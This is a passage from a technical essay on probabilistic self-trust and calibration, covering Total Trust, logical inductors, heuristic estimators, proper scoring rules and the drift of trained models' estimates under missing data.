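The condition has to cover all quantities, not just propositions. Dorst had earlier conjectured that trust about propositions, including conditional ones, would be enough, but two of his co-authors found a counterexample by computer. In it, the agent gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 to three possible situations and trusts the judge in this way. But a gamble that pays 29, −3 and −13 in the three situations has an expected value of −0.26 for the agent. The judge expects the gamble to gain 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the situation, so it would always take the gamble, which the agent thinks is a mistake. An agent that estimates a graded verdict could face the same problem even if it trusted the judge about every yes-or-no question.

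Dorst and colleagues also work out what a judge must be like to deserve this trust. Each set of credences that the judge might have must be a weighted average of the other sets it then thinks might be ideal and the credences it would have if told that its own were the ideal ones. The credences of the viewer of a hand at 20 would have to be an average of certainty about 20 and the credences of viewers at 19 and 21. But those viewers give some credence to 18 and 22, which the viewer at 20 rules out, so no such average matches the credences of the viewer at 20.

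A viewer whose credence tails off gradually can meet the condition. Suppose the viewer gives 1/3 to the true position, 1/6 to each neighbour, 1/12 to each position beyond those, and keeps halving around the dial, with a tiny adjustment where the two sides meet. The credences of a viewer at 20 are then a weighted average of certainty about 20 (weight 1/5), the credences of a viewer at 19 (2/5), and those of a viewer at 21 (2/5). For position 20 itself, this gives 1/5 + 2/5 × 1/6 + 2/5 × 1/6 = 1/3, which matches the credence we started with. An agent that hasn't seen the clock can totally trust this viewer, because its own credences are the average of those the viewer might have.

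| Viewer's credences | Credence in "even" if the hand is at an even position | Credence in "even" if the hand is at an odd position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Halving at each step | 5/9 | 4/9 | 1/2 |

### Trust when the averages differ

An agent can also have good reason to trust a judge when the agent's credence differs from the expected value of the judge's. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, the agent gives A a probability of 0.50, and the judge gives it 0.90 if it is true and 0.20 if it is false. The expected value of the judge's credence is 0.55. The agent should still prefer to base any decision about A on the judge's credence, because it is closer to the truth in both cases.

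A trader could try to profit from the gap of 0.05. The agent sells him a ticket on A today for 0.50 and later buys it back at the judge's price, which will be 0.90 or 0.20, so the agent expects to lose 0.05. Dorst and colleagues reply that the trader sets the later price after learning the judge's credence, so he isn't making a single fixed offer. They prove that a trader who has to fix the terms in advance can't lead an agent that totally trusts the judge into an expected loss. They are inclined to doubt that losses from variable prices show irrationality, but they think the issue needs more discussion.

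The agent's estimate can also differ from its expected value for the judge's credence when the judge has no doubts about its own credences, if the agent trusts it only on a single question. Suppose the judge gives A a credence of 1 in a quarter of cases, and A is always true in those. It gives 0 in another quarter, where A is always false, and 0.60 in the remaining half, where A is true half the time. The agent's estimate is 0.50, and its expected value for the judge's credence is 0.55. For any bet on A, the agent still does at least as well on average by letting the judge decide. If a ticket on A costs 0.55, the agent wouldn't buy one on its own estimate. The judge would buy in three-quarters of cases, for an average gain of 0.0875. The agent could do better still by changing 0.60 to 0.50 whenever the judge reports it. A foreseeable gap can therefore mean that the judge's number needs correcting,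 even though the uncorrected number is better than the agent's own.

Lower expected error on one measure is not enough to justify trust. Suppose the agent gives A a probability of 0.80, and the judge gives it 0.60 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The agent's expected squared error is 0.16 and the judge's is 0.128, so the judge looks more accurate. But the judge would never pay 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, while the agent expects to gain 0.10 from buying one. Dorst and colleagues credit the original version of this example to Richard Pettigrew. They prove that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the judge's estimates of every quantity to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure, unless the agent is certain that the two estimates agree. They call a measure reasonable if every set of credences gives its own estimate the best expected accuracy on that measure.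 Philosophers who think squared error is the only correct measure can't use this result to justify Total Trust.

Total Trust also requires a judge that is certain of something to be certain that the ideal judge would be certain of it, which some will find too strong. The viewer with equal thirds violates this requirement, because it is certain that the hand is between 19 and 21 but not certain that this certainty is ideal. Anyone who thinks equal thirds are the ideal response to a glance at the clock will conclude that an ideally rational judge may not deserve Total Trust. That seems reasonable, but the agent would still lose by letting this viewer decide whether to buy the ticket on "even". A judge can respond perfectly to its evidence and still give credences that others shouldn't act on without correction.

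Elga doubts that anyone should defer completely to a real adviser. If a forecaster confidently predicted a rain of eggplants, you would conclude that she was crazy. You should also have some doubt about your own ability to tell who the good advisers are. Dorst and colleagues agree that most deference is limited to particular questions. They conjecture that a version of Total Trust restricted to one question is equivalent to letting the judge make any decision that depends only on the answer to that question, but they leave one direction of the equivalence unproved. Letting the judge decide whether to buy a single ticket on A at price t requires much less. The agent's credence in A should be at least t on the supposition that the judge would buy, and at most t on the supposition that the judge would decline.

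## Can a reasoner with limited computing time meet the requirement?

A reasoner with limited computing time can meet the requirement in the long run, but the known guarantees don't limit how long this takes. In 2016 researchers described a procedure for estimating mathematical facts. The longer it runs, the closer its estimates come to its own expected later estimates. The procedure is far too slow to use, and its early estimates can be arbitrarily bad. Other researchers have since tried to state the requirement for a reasoner that works from a fixed list of arguments, but each condition they considered has a serious flaw.

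### Why the proof does not cover thinking

Take the agent that has its client's four hundred pages of instructions in memory but hasn't yet connected clauses 12, 87 and 301, which together forbid the early payment. It estimates a 60% chance that the ideal judge would approve and is about to spend an hour thinking about the instructions. It seems to be in the same position as an agent about to read a document, since it could find either that the instructions allow the payment or that they forbid it.

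The proof for conditionalizing agents doesn't apply here because it assumes that the agent's credences obey the laws of probability. One of those laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. The agent is certain of the three clauses, which together imply a ban on the payment, so to obey this law it must already give the ban a credence of 1. It must then give probability 0 to finding that the instructions allow the payment, and if the judge would disapprove of breaking the instructions, its estimate should already be 0. An agent that obeyed the law would satisfy the equality, but only because it would have nothing left to work out.

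*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a starker example. Suppose the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that obeys the laws of probability must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

The usual Dutch book argument sets too high a standard for the same reason. A trader who has worked out what the three clauses jointly imply can charge the agent 0.60 for a ticket that pays only if the judge approves, knowing that it will pay nothing. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted, a bookmaker can profit by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

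I. J. Good recognized this problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of coherence for limited reasoners. Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967. One way to weaken the standard is to require the agent to respect an implication only after proving it. The agent may then keep an estimate of 0.60 until it connects the clauses, but it could just as well keep 0.05 or 0.99. Nothing yet links its present estimate to its later one.

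Anyone with enough time could work out from the same four hundred pages that the agent's estimate will fall to 0. The agent already has the information needed to predict the fall, but it couldn't have made the prediction without doing the thinking. A requirement that a limited reasoner can meet therefore has to specify how much computing someone may use to predict the reasoner's revisions.

### Prices for mathematical claims

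Garrabrant's group included a limit on computing time in a weakened version of the Dutch book argument. They imagine a reasoner that posts a price between 0 and 1 each day for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner must buy or sell shares at its posted prices, so its price for a sentence serves as its credence in that sentence. The sentences can describe the output of a long computation, or even the reasoner's own prices on a later day.

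The deductive process is a slow source of proofs that supplies a growing list of established sentences. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to set sensible prices for sentences that the process hasn't listed yet.

The traders are strategies that decide what to buy and sell based on the prices so far. A trader must work out its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It exploits the reasoner if, across the possibilities that the proofs so far leave open, there is a limit to what it could lose but no limit to what it could gain. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever and the proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day never has more than 5 at risk, and after day 10 it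 gains 0.50 every day.

A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce one for any deductive process. On day n, their program combines the orders of a growing list of traders, scaled down so that none can exceed its budget. It then searches for prices at which the combined orders would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ, whatever turns out to be true, so the total gain over all days stays below 1. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders have to vary continuously with the prices. If a trader would buy a sentence at 0.40 and sell it at 0.60, it does neither at some price in between.

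Suppose the reasoner sees a new payment each day, with the client's instructions in formal language, and a fixed but very slow program computes the ideal judge's verdict from them. If the verdict is always approval, the reasoner will learn to give approval on day n a probability close to 1, even if running the program for that payment would take years. If 60% of the verdicts are approvals and no fast method can tell which, its probability for approval will settle near 60%. Similarly, the reasoner will come to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, provided no fast method predicts the digits.

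The reasoner can also learn from observations. If it conditions its prices on a new sentence, such as a report of what the client said on the phone, the result is still a logical inductor. A single set of prices can therefore represent uncertainty about facts as well as uncertainty about what follows from them.

### Expected later prices

On day n, the reasoner's expected value of a quantity X, written E_n[X], comes from its prices for sentences such as "X is greater than 0.1" and "X is greater than 0.2". The steps between these thresholds get finer as the days go by. Let X_1, X_2 and so on be a list of quantities between 0 and 1, one for each day, whose definitions a program can write out quickly, even if their values are very hard to compute. The verdicts on the daily payments are an example.

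The theorems also use a deferral function f, which assigns a later day f(n) to each day n. It could be the next day, or it could be day 2ⁿ, by which time the reasoner will have thought for vastly longer. The function mustn't itself be so hard to compute that the day arrives before anyone can identify it. For any such function,

E_n[X_n] ≈ E_n[E_{f(n)}[X_n]],

where ≈ means that the difference between the two sides tends to zero as n grows. This theorem has the name Expected Future Expectations. The version for a list of plain true-or-false sentences φ_1, φ_2 and so on, called No Expected Net Update, is

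P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n[P_{f(n)}(φ_n)].

In the long run, the reasoner therefore can't price today's verdict at 0.60 while expecting an average price of 0.66 after more thought. If it did this on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share in approval for 0.60 and sell, for 0.66, a contract that pays p, the price of approval on day f(n).

| Transaction | Trader's cash |
|---|---|
| Today: buy a share in approval | −0.60 |
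| Today: sell the contract on the later price | +0.66 |
| Day f(n): sell the share | +p |
| When the later price is established: pay out on the contract | −p |
| Total | +0.06 |

The trader gains 0.06 whatever p is, and it can repeat the trade indefinitely. A complete strategy would also have to vary continuously with the prices and keep only a few contracts open at a time, since the deductive process may take a long time to confirm the price on day f(n). Rescorla's objection to van Fraassen's Dutch book doesn't apply here, because the reasoner posts its prices and anyone can calculate them.

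The results so far concern only the reasoner's own expectations, but other theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues concern the frequencies that a statistician would check. They apply to any endless series of cases chosen by a rule that a fast program could follow, including a rule that uses the prices. If the true value of each case becomes available before the next one comes up, the average difference between the reasoner's estimates and the true values tends to zero. If the answers arrive more slowly, the theorem guarantees only that the average difference keeps returning close to zero. This matches the earlier demand that revisions should average zero within every group of cases the agent could have identified, except that the group must now be one that a fast program could identify.

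### Trusting the later price

Revisions can average zero and still be misleading, as in the example of the unmarked clock. Suppose a reasoner whose estimate is 0.60 expects a night's calculation to move it to 0.90 or 0.30 with equal probability. The reasoner also thinks the judge would approve in 50% of the cases where the estimate ends at 0.90 and in 70% of the cases where it ends at 0.30.

The Self-Trust theorem rules this out in the long run. Roughly, it requires that

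P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) is at least p,

with an error that tends to zero. In the example, the reasoner's estimate given a later price above 0.80 should be at least 0.80, but it is 0.50. The condition has the same "at least" form as Total Trust. It follows from a stronger version of the expected-price theorem, in which the reasoner may weight each case by a number that depends on its later prices.

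The rough statement has exceptions, because a sentence can refer to the reasoner's own later estimate. Suppose a client's instructions allow early payment if and only if, at noon on Friday, the reasoner's estimate of the probability that the judge would approve it is below 0.50. Suppose also that the judge would follow the instructions. The judge would disapprove if Friday's estimate were at least 0.50, so on Monday the reasoner should give approval a probability of 0 conditional on that happening.

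No reasoner can satisfy van Fraassen's exact principle in this case. Let r be Friday's estimate. If r is below 0.50, the judge would certainly approve, so Monday's estimate, conditional on Friday's being r, should be 1. If r is 0.50 or more, that conditional estimate should be 0. It doesn't equal r in either case.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting the reasoner use the later price only to limited precision. They replace the yes-or-no test of whether the price exceeds p with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a narrow band of prices just above p. The reasoner can then suppose that its later price is very close to 0.50, but not that it falls on a particular side of 0.50.

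They also prove that when a logical inductor meets a long series of such sentences, its price on the day in question approaches the threshold and stays so close that no fast trader can tell which side it is on. If the threshold is 0.80, the price looks to a fast trader 80% likely to be slightly below it. The sentence is true when the price is below the threshold, so 0.80 is a reasonable price. If the reasoner supposes on an earlier day that the price will be extremely close to 0.80, it can give the sentence a probability of roughly 0.80, but if it could suppose that the price would be exactly 0.80, it should give the sentence a probability near 0.

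This exception won't matter for most verdicts, since the judge's view of a payment rarely depends on whether the agent's estimate is 0.499 or 0.501. But it shows that a reasoner can't defer to its later estimate without qualification when that estimate helps determine the answer.

### How long is the long run?

The theorems guarantee nothing about the prices on any particular day. If someone changes all of a logical inductor's prices on the 23rd day to 0, or ruins its prices for the first million days, the result is still a logical inductor. An agent that has to decide about a payment on Monday therefore can't use the theorems to show that Monday's estimate is any good.

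The early prices may violate the laws of probability. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner that hasn't yet learned how "and" works might price a sentence ψ at 0.01 and "φ and ψ" at 0.12 on day 17. Dividing the second price by the first gives φ a conditional probability of 1,200% given ψ, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional probabilities at 1.

No program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price always stays within that margin of 1. Such a program would let us determine whether any given sentence is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, which no program can do in general. We would search for a proof of the sentence while checking whether its price is still too low after the calculated day. If the sentence isn't a theorem, its price settles below 1, and the check eventually shows this for some margin.

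The procedure also doesn't choose what to think about, but an agent with an hour to consider one payment would have to. Its inventors describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Still, the result shows that the requirement makes sense for a reasoner that isn't logically omniscient, because such a reasoner's estimates can, in the long run, equal its expected later ones. It also suggests that an ordinary agent can realistically aim to remove the revisions that a rule that takes little computation could have predicted. If an agent's estimate falls by 0.05 on average whenever it finishes reading a long set of instructions, it should start lower when the instructions are long. It doesn't need to foresee the effects of particular clauses, which it could find only by working through them.

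### The limit as a judge

A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges to a limit. If the price kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could buy and sell forever at a profit. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and they are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute. They are what the reasoner would believe after thinking forever, so they are a natural candidate for an ideal judge's opinion.

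If the axioms settle the verdict on a payment, the limiting price of approval equals that verdict, 1 or 0; otherwise it is strictly between 0 and 1. The limit therefore corresponds to the rational judge with limited evidence and matches the ideal judge only on questions the axioms settle.

A reasoner that wanted to know what it would conclude after thinking forever would need its present price to equal its expected limiting price. The theorems don't establish this, because they only cover the price on day f(n), however distant. The reasoner may never reach its limiting price, and in general no program can compute that price. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) asked whether some logical inductor has this property. He wanted Peano arithmetic to prove that the limiting prices exist, and the present price of each sentence to approach the reasoner's expected value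 for that sentence's limiting price.

He gave an example that satisfies the first condition but not the second. He added a rule to an ordinary logical inductor that sets every price to 0 forever if the deductive process ever produces a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the rule never takes effect. Peano arithmetic can prove that the limits exist, because the prices converge in the usual way if it is consistent and go to 0 if it isn't. But by Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the limiting price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays below 1.

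If that limiting price is 0.95, the reasoner will eventually price an obvious truth at nearly 1 while expecting its limiting price to be only 0.95. It will therefore expect its estimate to fall by about 0.05 because of a rule that will never take effect.

A reader replied to Garrabrant with a different rule. If a contradiction appeared, the deductive process would discard it and then add arbitrary sentences consistent with the earlier ones. Peano arithmetic could then prove that the prices converge either way. But the reader later marked a central step of the argument as false and suspected that the construction didn't work.

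In a second comment, the same reader sketched a proof that the equality does hold conditional on Peano arithmetic being consistent. If the sketch is right, any difference between the present price and the expected limit comes from possibilities in which the reasoner's own axioms are contradictory. That seems reasonable, because an agent has good reason to defer to what it would conclude after unlimited thought if its starting assumptions are sound, but little reason if they aren't.

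### Estimates from a fixed set of arguments

A logical inductor learns which methods of prediction have worked in the past. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a heuristic estimator, which instead bases its estimates on the arguments it is given. The estimator, written G, takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). It works somewhat like a program that checks proofs, except that the arguments needn't be conclusive and the output is a number.

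The main example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its expected value is 4.5 and the estimate for all twenty is 90. The arguments then establish the digits one at a time.

| Arguments considered | Estimate of the sum |
|---|---|
| None | 20 × 4.5 = 90 |
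| The digit for √101 is 5 | 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5 |
| The digit for √102 is 4 | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90 |
| All twenty digits | 78 |

The total fall of 12 is consistent with an unbiased estimate. The sum of twenty random digits has a standard deviation of about 12.8, so a reasonable starting estimate will often be wrong by this much. The fall would be a sign of bias only if the estimator could have foreseen it from the arguments it had.

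Christiano and colleagues hold that it shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, and their simplest version of this principle is iterated estimation. If Π′ is a smaller set of arguments contained in Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

After seeing only the digit for √101, the estimator should expect its estimate after two digits to be 90.5. That later estimate will actually be 90, which a calculator could find at once. But the estimator must use only the arguments it has received, so it treats the digit for √102 as unknown until someone supplies the calculation.

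Their other condition, error orthogonality, concerns the relation between errors and estimates. Take the estimator's error about Y after it has considered all of Π, and multiply it by its estimate of any quantity X from part of Π. Judged from any part of Π, the estimated product should be zero:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0,

where Π₁ and Π₂ are both contained in Π. Otherwise, the estimator could improve its estimate of Y by adding or subtracting some multiple of its estimate of X.

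This condition is useful for the earlier agent that satisfied the averaged equality but not van Fraassen's principle. It expected to reach 0.80 or 0.30, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and thought the judge would approve in 70% and 45% of those cases. The average product of the error and the later credence is

0.6 × (0.70 − 0.80) × 0.80 + 0.4 × (0.45 − 0.30) × 0.30 = −0.03.

Since this isn't zero, the condition detects a fault that the averaged equality misses. The negative sign means high credences tend to be too high and low ones too low.

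The restriction to parts of Π matters because someone with more information can usually predict an error. Once the estimator knows that the digit for √101 is 5, it can see that its original estimate of 90 was 0.5 too low. That doesn't make 90 a bad estimate for someone who hasn't seen the digit.

Christiano and colleagues worry that an estimator might satisfy iterated estimation just by recognizing when it is asked to estimate G(Y | Π) and returning its present estimate of Y. It would then pass the test without any insight into how the further arguments bear on Y. They don't know whether their other requirements, such as respecting proofs about the size of Y, would rule this out. A similar worry applies to training a neural network to give consistent estimates.

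This trick is harder to use with a logical inductor, because the contract on its later price eventually pays out that price. If its forecasts of the price were wrong in a way that a fast program could detect, a trader would profit. The rules for a heuristic estimator don't compare the forecast with what happens.

### Testing the errors from outside

Christiano and colleagues therefore also tried a condition that one could check against true values. Choose a range of similar problems and a probability for each. An estimate is accurate with respect to a quantity X if the error multiplied by X averages zero over those problems:

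average of (Y − estimate) × X = 0.

If X is always 1, the condition requires the errors to average zero overall. If X is 1 for payments and 0 for refunds, it requires them to average zero among payments. If X is the estimate itself, the errors must not tend to rise or fall with the estimate. The condition therefore specifies exactly what a statistician should check, once someone has chosen the range of problems and the quantities that the estimator should have considered.

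For example, let Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3b ignores a, so its error is 2a. This error averages zero and is unrelated to the size of the estimate. But the estimate isn't accurate with respect to a, because adding 2a would remove the error completely. In general, an estimate is accurate with respect to X exactly when adding a multiple of X can't reduce its average squared error.

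If an estimator has several partial estimates of Y, linear regression can in principle find the weighted sum that is accurate with respect to all of them. But calculating the weights requires information about how the partial estimates overlap, which can be very hard to work out.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the expected product of several correlated, normally distributed quantities with mean zero. For four such quantities, the expected product is the sum of three terms, one for each way of dividing them into pairs. Each term is the product of the two pairs' covariances. For twenty quantities, there are 654,729,075 terms. A partial estimate might divide the twenty into five groups of four and include only the terms that pair quantities within the same group. There are 243 of these, and a program can add them up quickly by multiplying five sums of three terms each.

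Someone else might group the quantities differently and obtain another 243 terms. If the two sets have no terms in common, the best combination is the sum of the two estimates. If the sets are identical, each estimate should get a weight of one half to avoid double counting. If they share 27 terms, each estimate should get a weight of 243 / (243 + 27) = 0.9. These weights are right on average over the problems the paper considers, in which the covariances are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

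The overlap is easy to count in small examples, but the paper proves that counting it in general is #P-hard. That makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. The proof covers only weighted sums of the two estimates, but the paper conjectures that no other efficient way of combining them would be accurate either. It also gives a sampling method that produces approximately accurate combinations, but this can take extremely long when the partial estimates are nearly duplicates of each other.

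An agent that weighs several arguments about a verdict has a similar problem. Two arguments against the early payment may both rely on clause 87, and the agent will count the clause twice unless it notices that they share it. Even an agent that evaluates each argument correctly may not have time to work out how much the arguments have in common.

The second case study concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant except that it adds every term and subtracts none. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. The permanent of a large matrix is extremely hard to compute, but one can estimate it from the row sums, the column sums, or the sum of all the entries.

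Take the matrix with rows (4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), whose permanent is 0.41. The row and column estimates are both 0.41, and the estimate from the total is about 2.31. For two-by-two matrices with independent standard normal entries, the regression formula adds the row and column estimates, subtracts the estimate from the total, and adds 0.5. In this case it gives

0.41 + 0.41 − 2.31 + 0.5 = −0.99.

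The permanent of a matrix with only positive entries can't be negative, so the negative estimate must be wrong, even though two of the three estimates it combines were exactly right. The method's errors still pass the chosen tests on average over the whole range of matrices. Christiano and colleagues found another natural way to combine the three estimates, by multiplication, that never gives a negative result for such a matrix, but it isn't accurate with respect to those estimates. They concluded that accuracy over a range of problems is unlikely to be the right way to make their principle precise. An agent estimating a verdict scored from 0 to 1 would fail in the same way if it combined several reasonable estimates and got a number below 0.

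## Why would a trained model's estimates drift as it sees more of a case?

A trained model's estimates drift when its average error on partial cases differs from its average error on fuller ones. A model with the lowest possible expected squared error on partial cases would not drift, as long as the mix of cases stayed the same. Real models drift because their training used a different mix of cases or did not reach that minimum.

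### What perfect training would produce

Suppose developers have a large collection of past payments and know the ideal judge's verdict on each. They show a model partial cases, meaning files from which some documents may be missing, and label each one with the verdict on the payment. The model outputs a number m, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average of (V − m)². Take all the files that look the same to the model, and let p be their average verdict. Among those files,

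average of (V − m)² = average of (V − p)² + (p − m)².

Only the last term depends on m, and it is zero when m = p, so the model with the lowest error outputs E[V | part seen] for every partial case. If the judge would approve 60% of the payments whose file lacks the document, the best output for those payments is 0.60, which gives an average squared error of 0.24. An output of 0.70 would raise that error to 0.25.

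The successive outputs of such a model form a martingale. Once the document arrives, the model outputs 0.80 or 0.30, and the probability-weighted average of these is 0.60, by the same cancellation as in the proof for conditionalizing agents. Here the probabilities are frequencies in a real population of cases, so the result holds on the objective reading of "expected", and a statistician who checked the model's record would find no drift.

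Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster can't expect to lower its penalty by reporting a probability other than the one it holds. Another is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. Waghmare and Ziegel show that a rule is strictly proper if and only if, in every prediction problem, the true conditional distribution given the input is the only forecast with the lowest expected score. A developer could therefore train on any strictly proper rule and aim at the same estimates. For a graded verdict, *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) describes the losses that only the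 conditional mean minimizes, which are the Bregman divergences, the same family of distances used in the accuracy argument for the equality.

Other penalties make the estimates drift. If training minimized the absolute error |V − m|, the best output at a 60% chance of approval would be 1, and the model would drift like the earlier agent that rounded its estimates to "yes" or "no". A different target can have a similar effect. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring an unfinished text by its best possible completion, which makes sense for a system that will choose how the text continues. For the early payment, this method would give an estimate of 0.80 before the document arrived, which is 0.20 too high if the system can't choose what the document contains.

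### Drift as a difference between biases

Write M_k for the model's output after k pieces of the case, and I_k for the output of the perfectly trained model, E[V | first k pieces]. The model's bias at that stage is b_k = M_k − I_k. Each revision then has two parts:

M_{k+1} − M_k = (I_{k+1} − I_k) + (b_{k+1} − b_k).

The first bracket averages zero given the first k pieces, because the perfect outputs form a martingale. This leaves

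expected revision = E[b_{k+1} | first k pieces] − b_k.

The Doob decomposition, from probability theory, is a general version of this separation. It splits any sequence of estimates with finite averages, in exactly one way, into a martingale and a part that one could predict a step ahead, which is the drift. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) applies the decomposition to text generation.

Four models of the early payment show how little the size of a drift reveals about the errors behind it.

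| Model | Before the document | If favourable | If unfavourable | Average afterwards | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Equally biased at both stages | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Starts too low | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Ends too high | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.10 |

The model with equal biases doesn't drift, although it is wrong by 0.15 at every stage. The last two models have the same drift, but one is wrong only at the start and the other only at the end. A drift proves that at least one stage is wrong, and an investigator needs some true verdicts to find out which. Measuring the drift doesn't require any verdicts. *Martingale Score* (2025) relies on this to test language models, regressing each revision on the estimate that preceded it.

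If the later stage is right on average, the drift d equals −b_k, so adding d to the earlier output gives I_k. The earlier squared error was the unavoidable part plus d², so this correction lowers the mean squared error by the average of d². For the model that starts too low, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.24. For the model that ends too high, adding d would move a correct 0.60 to 0.70 and raise the error from 0.24 to 0.25.

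The gain also depends on how specifically one can predict the drift. In the earlier example, revisions averaged +0.10 for payments and −0.10 for refunds, so they cancelled overall. Correcting each group by its own average would lower the error by 0.01, but correcting both by the overall average would change nothing.

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, exactly when no rule for relabelling its outputs, such as "replace 0.50 with 0.60", would lower its expected loss under a strictly proper loss function. Likewise, if a model's estimates drift predictably towards a sound later estimate, training missed an easy improvement. A natural first question is whether training included any partial cases.

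### Training on complete cases only

If a model is trained only on complete files, its training loss doesn't depend on its outputs for incomplete ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's responses. Some developers use these scores to steer a response while the language model is still writing it, so the reward model has to score unfinished text. But a reward model trained only on finished responses may give unfinished ones any score. In the paper's extreme example, it scores every unfinished response 0 and gives the correct score only at the last word. Its training loss is as low as possible, but it offers no guidance until the response is nearly over.

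They also show that if each unfinished response gets the label of the finished response it came from, the difference between two partial scores gives the probability that the first text was the beginning of the preferred response. This assumes unlimited data and a flexible enough model, and is the counterpart for comparisons of the squared-error result. People would find it hard to compare unfinished responses, but they only need to judge finished ones.

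A real network will probably treat an incomplete file much like the complete files it most resembles, so its outputs are unlikely to be random. Which complete files those are depends on how the network represents the gap.

### Blanks read as bad news

Suppose the developers trained the model on complete files, coding the document as 1 if it was favourable and 0 if it was unfavourable. The model learned to output 0.80 for a 1 and 0.30 for a 0, both correct. In use, the document often arrives late, and the software fills the gap with a 0. The model can't distinguish the missing document from an unfavourable one, so it outputs 0.30.

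When the document arrives, the output rises from 0.30 to 0.80 with probability 0.6 and stays at 0.30 with probability 0.4, so it averages 0.60. Anyone who knows how the software works can therefore predict an average rise of 0.30. The bias is −0.30 before the document and zero afterwards. Adding the predicted rise to the earlier output lowers its squared error from 0.33 to 0.24, a difference of 0.30².

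The model's first estimate is lower when more documents are missing. If the file should hold two such documents, independent given the verdict, the model treats two blanks like two unfavourable documents and outputs 0.11. Its average output rises to 0.36 after the first document arrives and 0.60 after the second. The average rises only because the file is filling up, although the estimates seem to show steadily growing support for the payment.

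Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, found this kind of drift in medical records. They trained a network to predict whether hospital patients would die, with zeros in place of missing examination results. They then took one patient and varied how many results the network received. The predicted probability of death rose with the number of results, although the data contained no such trend, so in this case the zeros lowered the prediction. In similar networks for recommending films, the predicted ratings changed with the number of films a user had rated.

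The estimates drift partly because missing entries are filled in with zeros, and in a network that only multiplies and adds, a zero contributes nothing to the sum. Yi and colleagues prove that, if the weights and inputs are random and independent, the expected output of such a network is proportional to the share of entries present. They saw this trend in their own networks even before training, and it disappeared when they rescaled each input by the number of known entries.

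Training on files with gaps doesn't fully solve the problem if the model still can't tell a blank from an unfavourable document. Suppose half the training files lack the document, for reasons unconnected with the case. A 0 then means a blank in 50% of files and an unfavourable document in 20%, so the best output for it is

(0.5 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30) / 0.7 = 0.51.

Once the document arrives, the outputs average 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.51 = 0.69, a foreseeable rise of about 0.17. The model has the lowest error possible with its inputs, and it is calibrated over the training files as a whole. Its estimates drift because it has to give the same answer whether the document is missing or unfavourable, although the correct answers are 0.60 and 0.30 respectively.

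The harm can be slight when the documents overlap. *Naive imputation implicitly regularizes high-dimensional linear models* (2023) studies linear models trained on inputs with entries missing at random. Filling the gaps with zeros has an effect comparable to that of ridge regression, a standard technique that shrinks a model's weights. The resulting bias is small if a few underlying factors account for most of the variation in the inputs. If ten documents largely repeat one another, the model can get most of the tenth's information from the other nine.

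A language model may treat the absence of a fact as a "no", even though its text input can state that something is missing. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, asked models whether an item was absent from a record, and varied only whether the record covered the whole question. A complete index of a conference's papers can show that no title contains a certain phrase, but the top twenty search results can't. Models from three families often answered "no" from partial records, especially when the wording only implied that the records were partial. Changing the prompt tended to replace this mistake with the opposite one, answering "unknown" when the record was complete.

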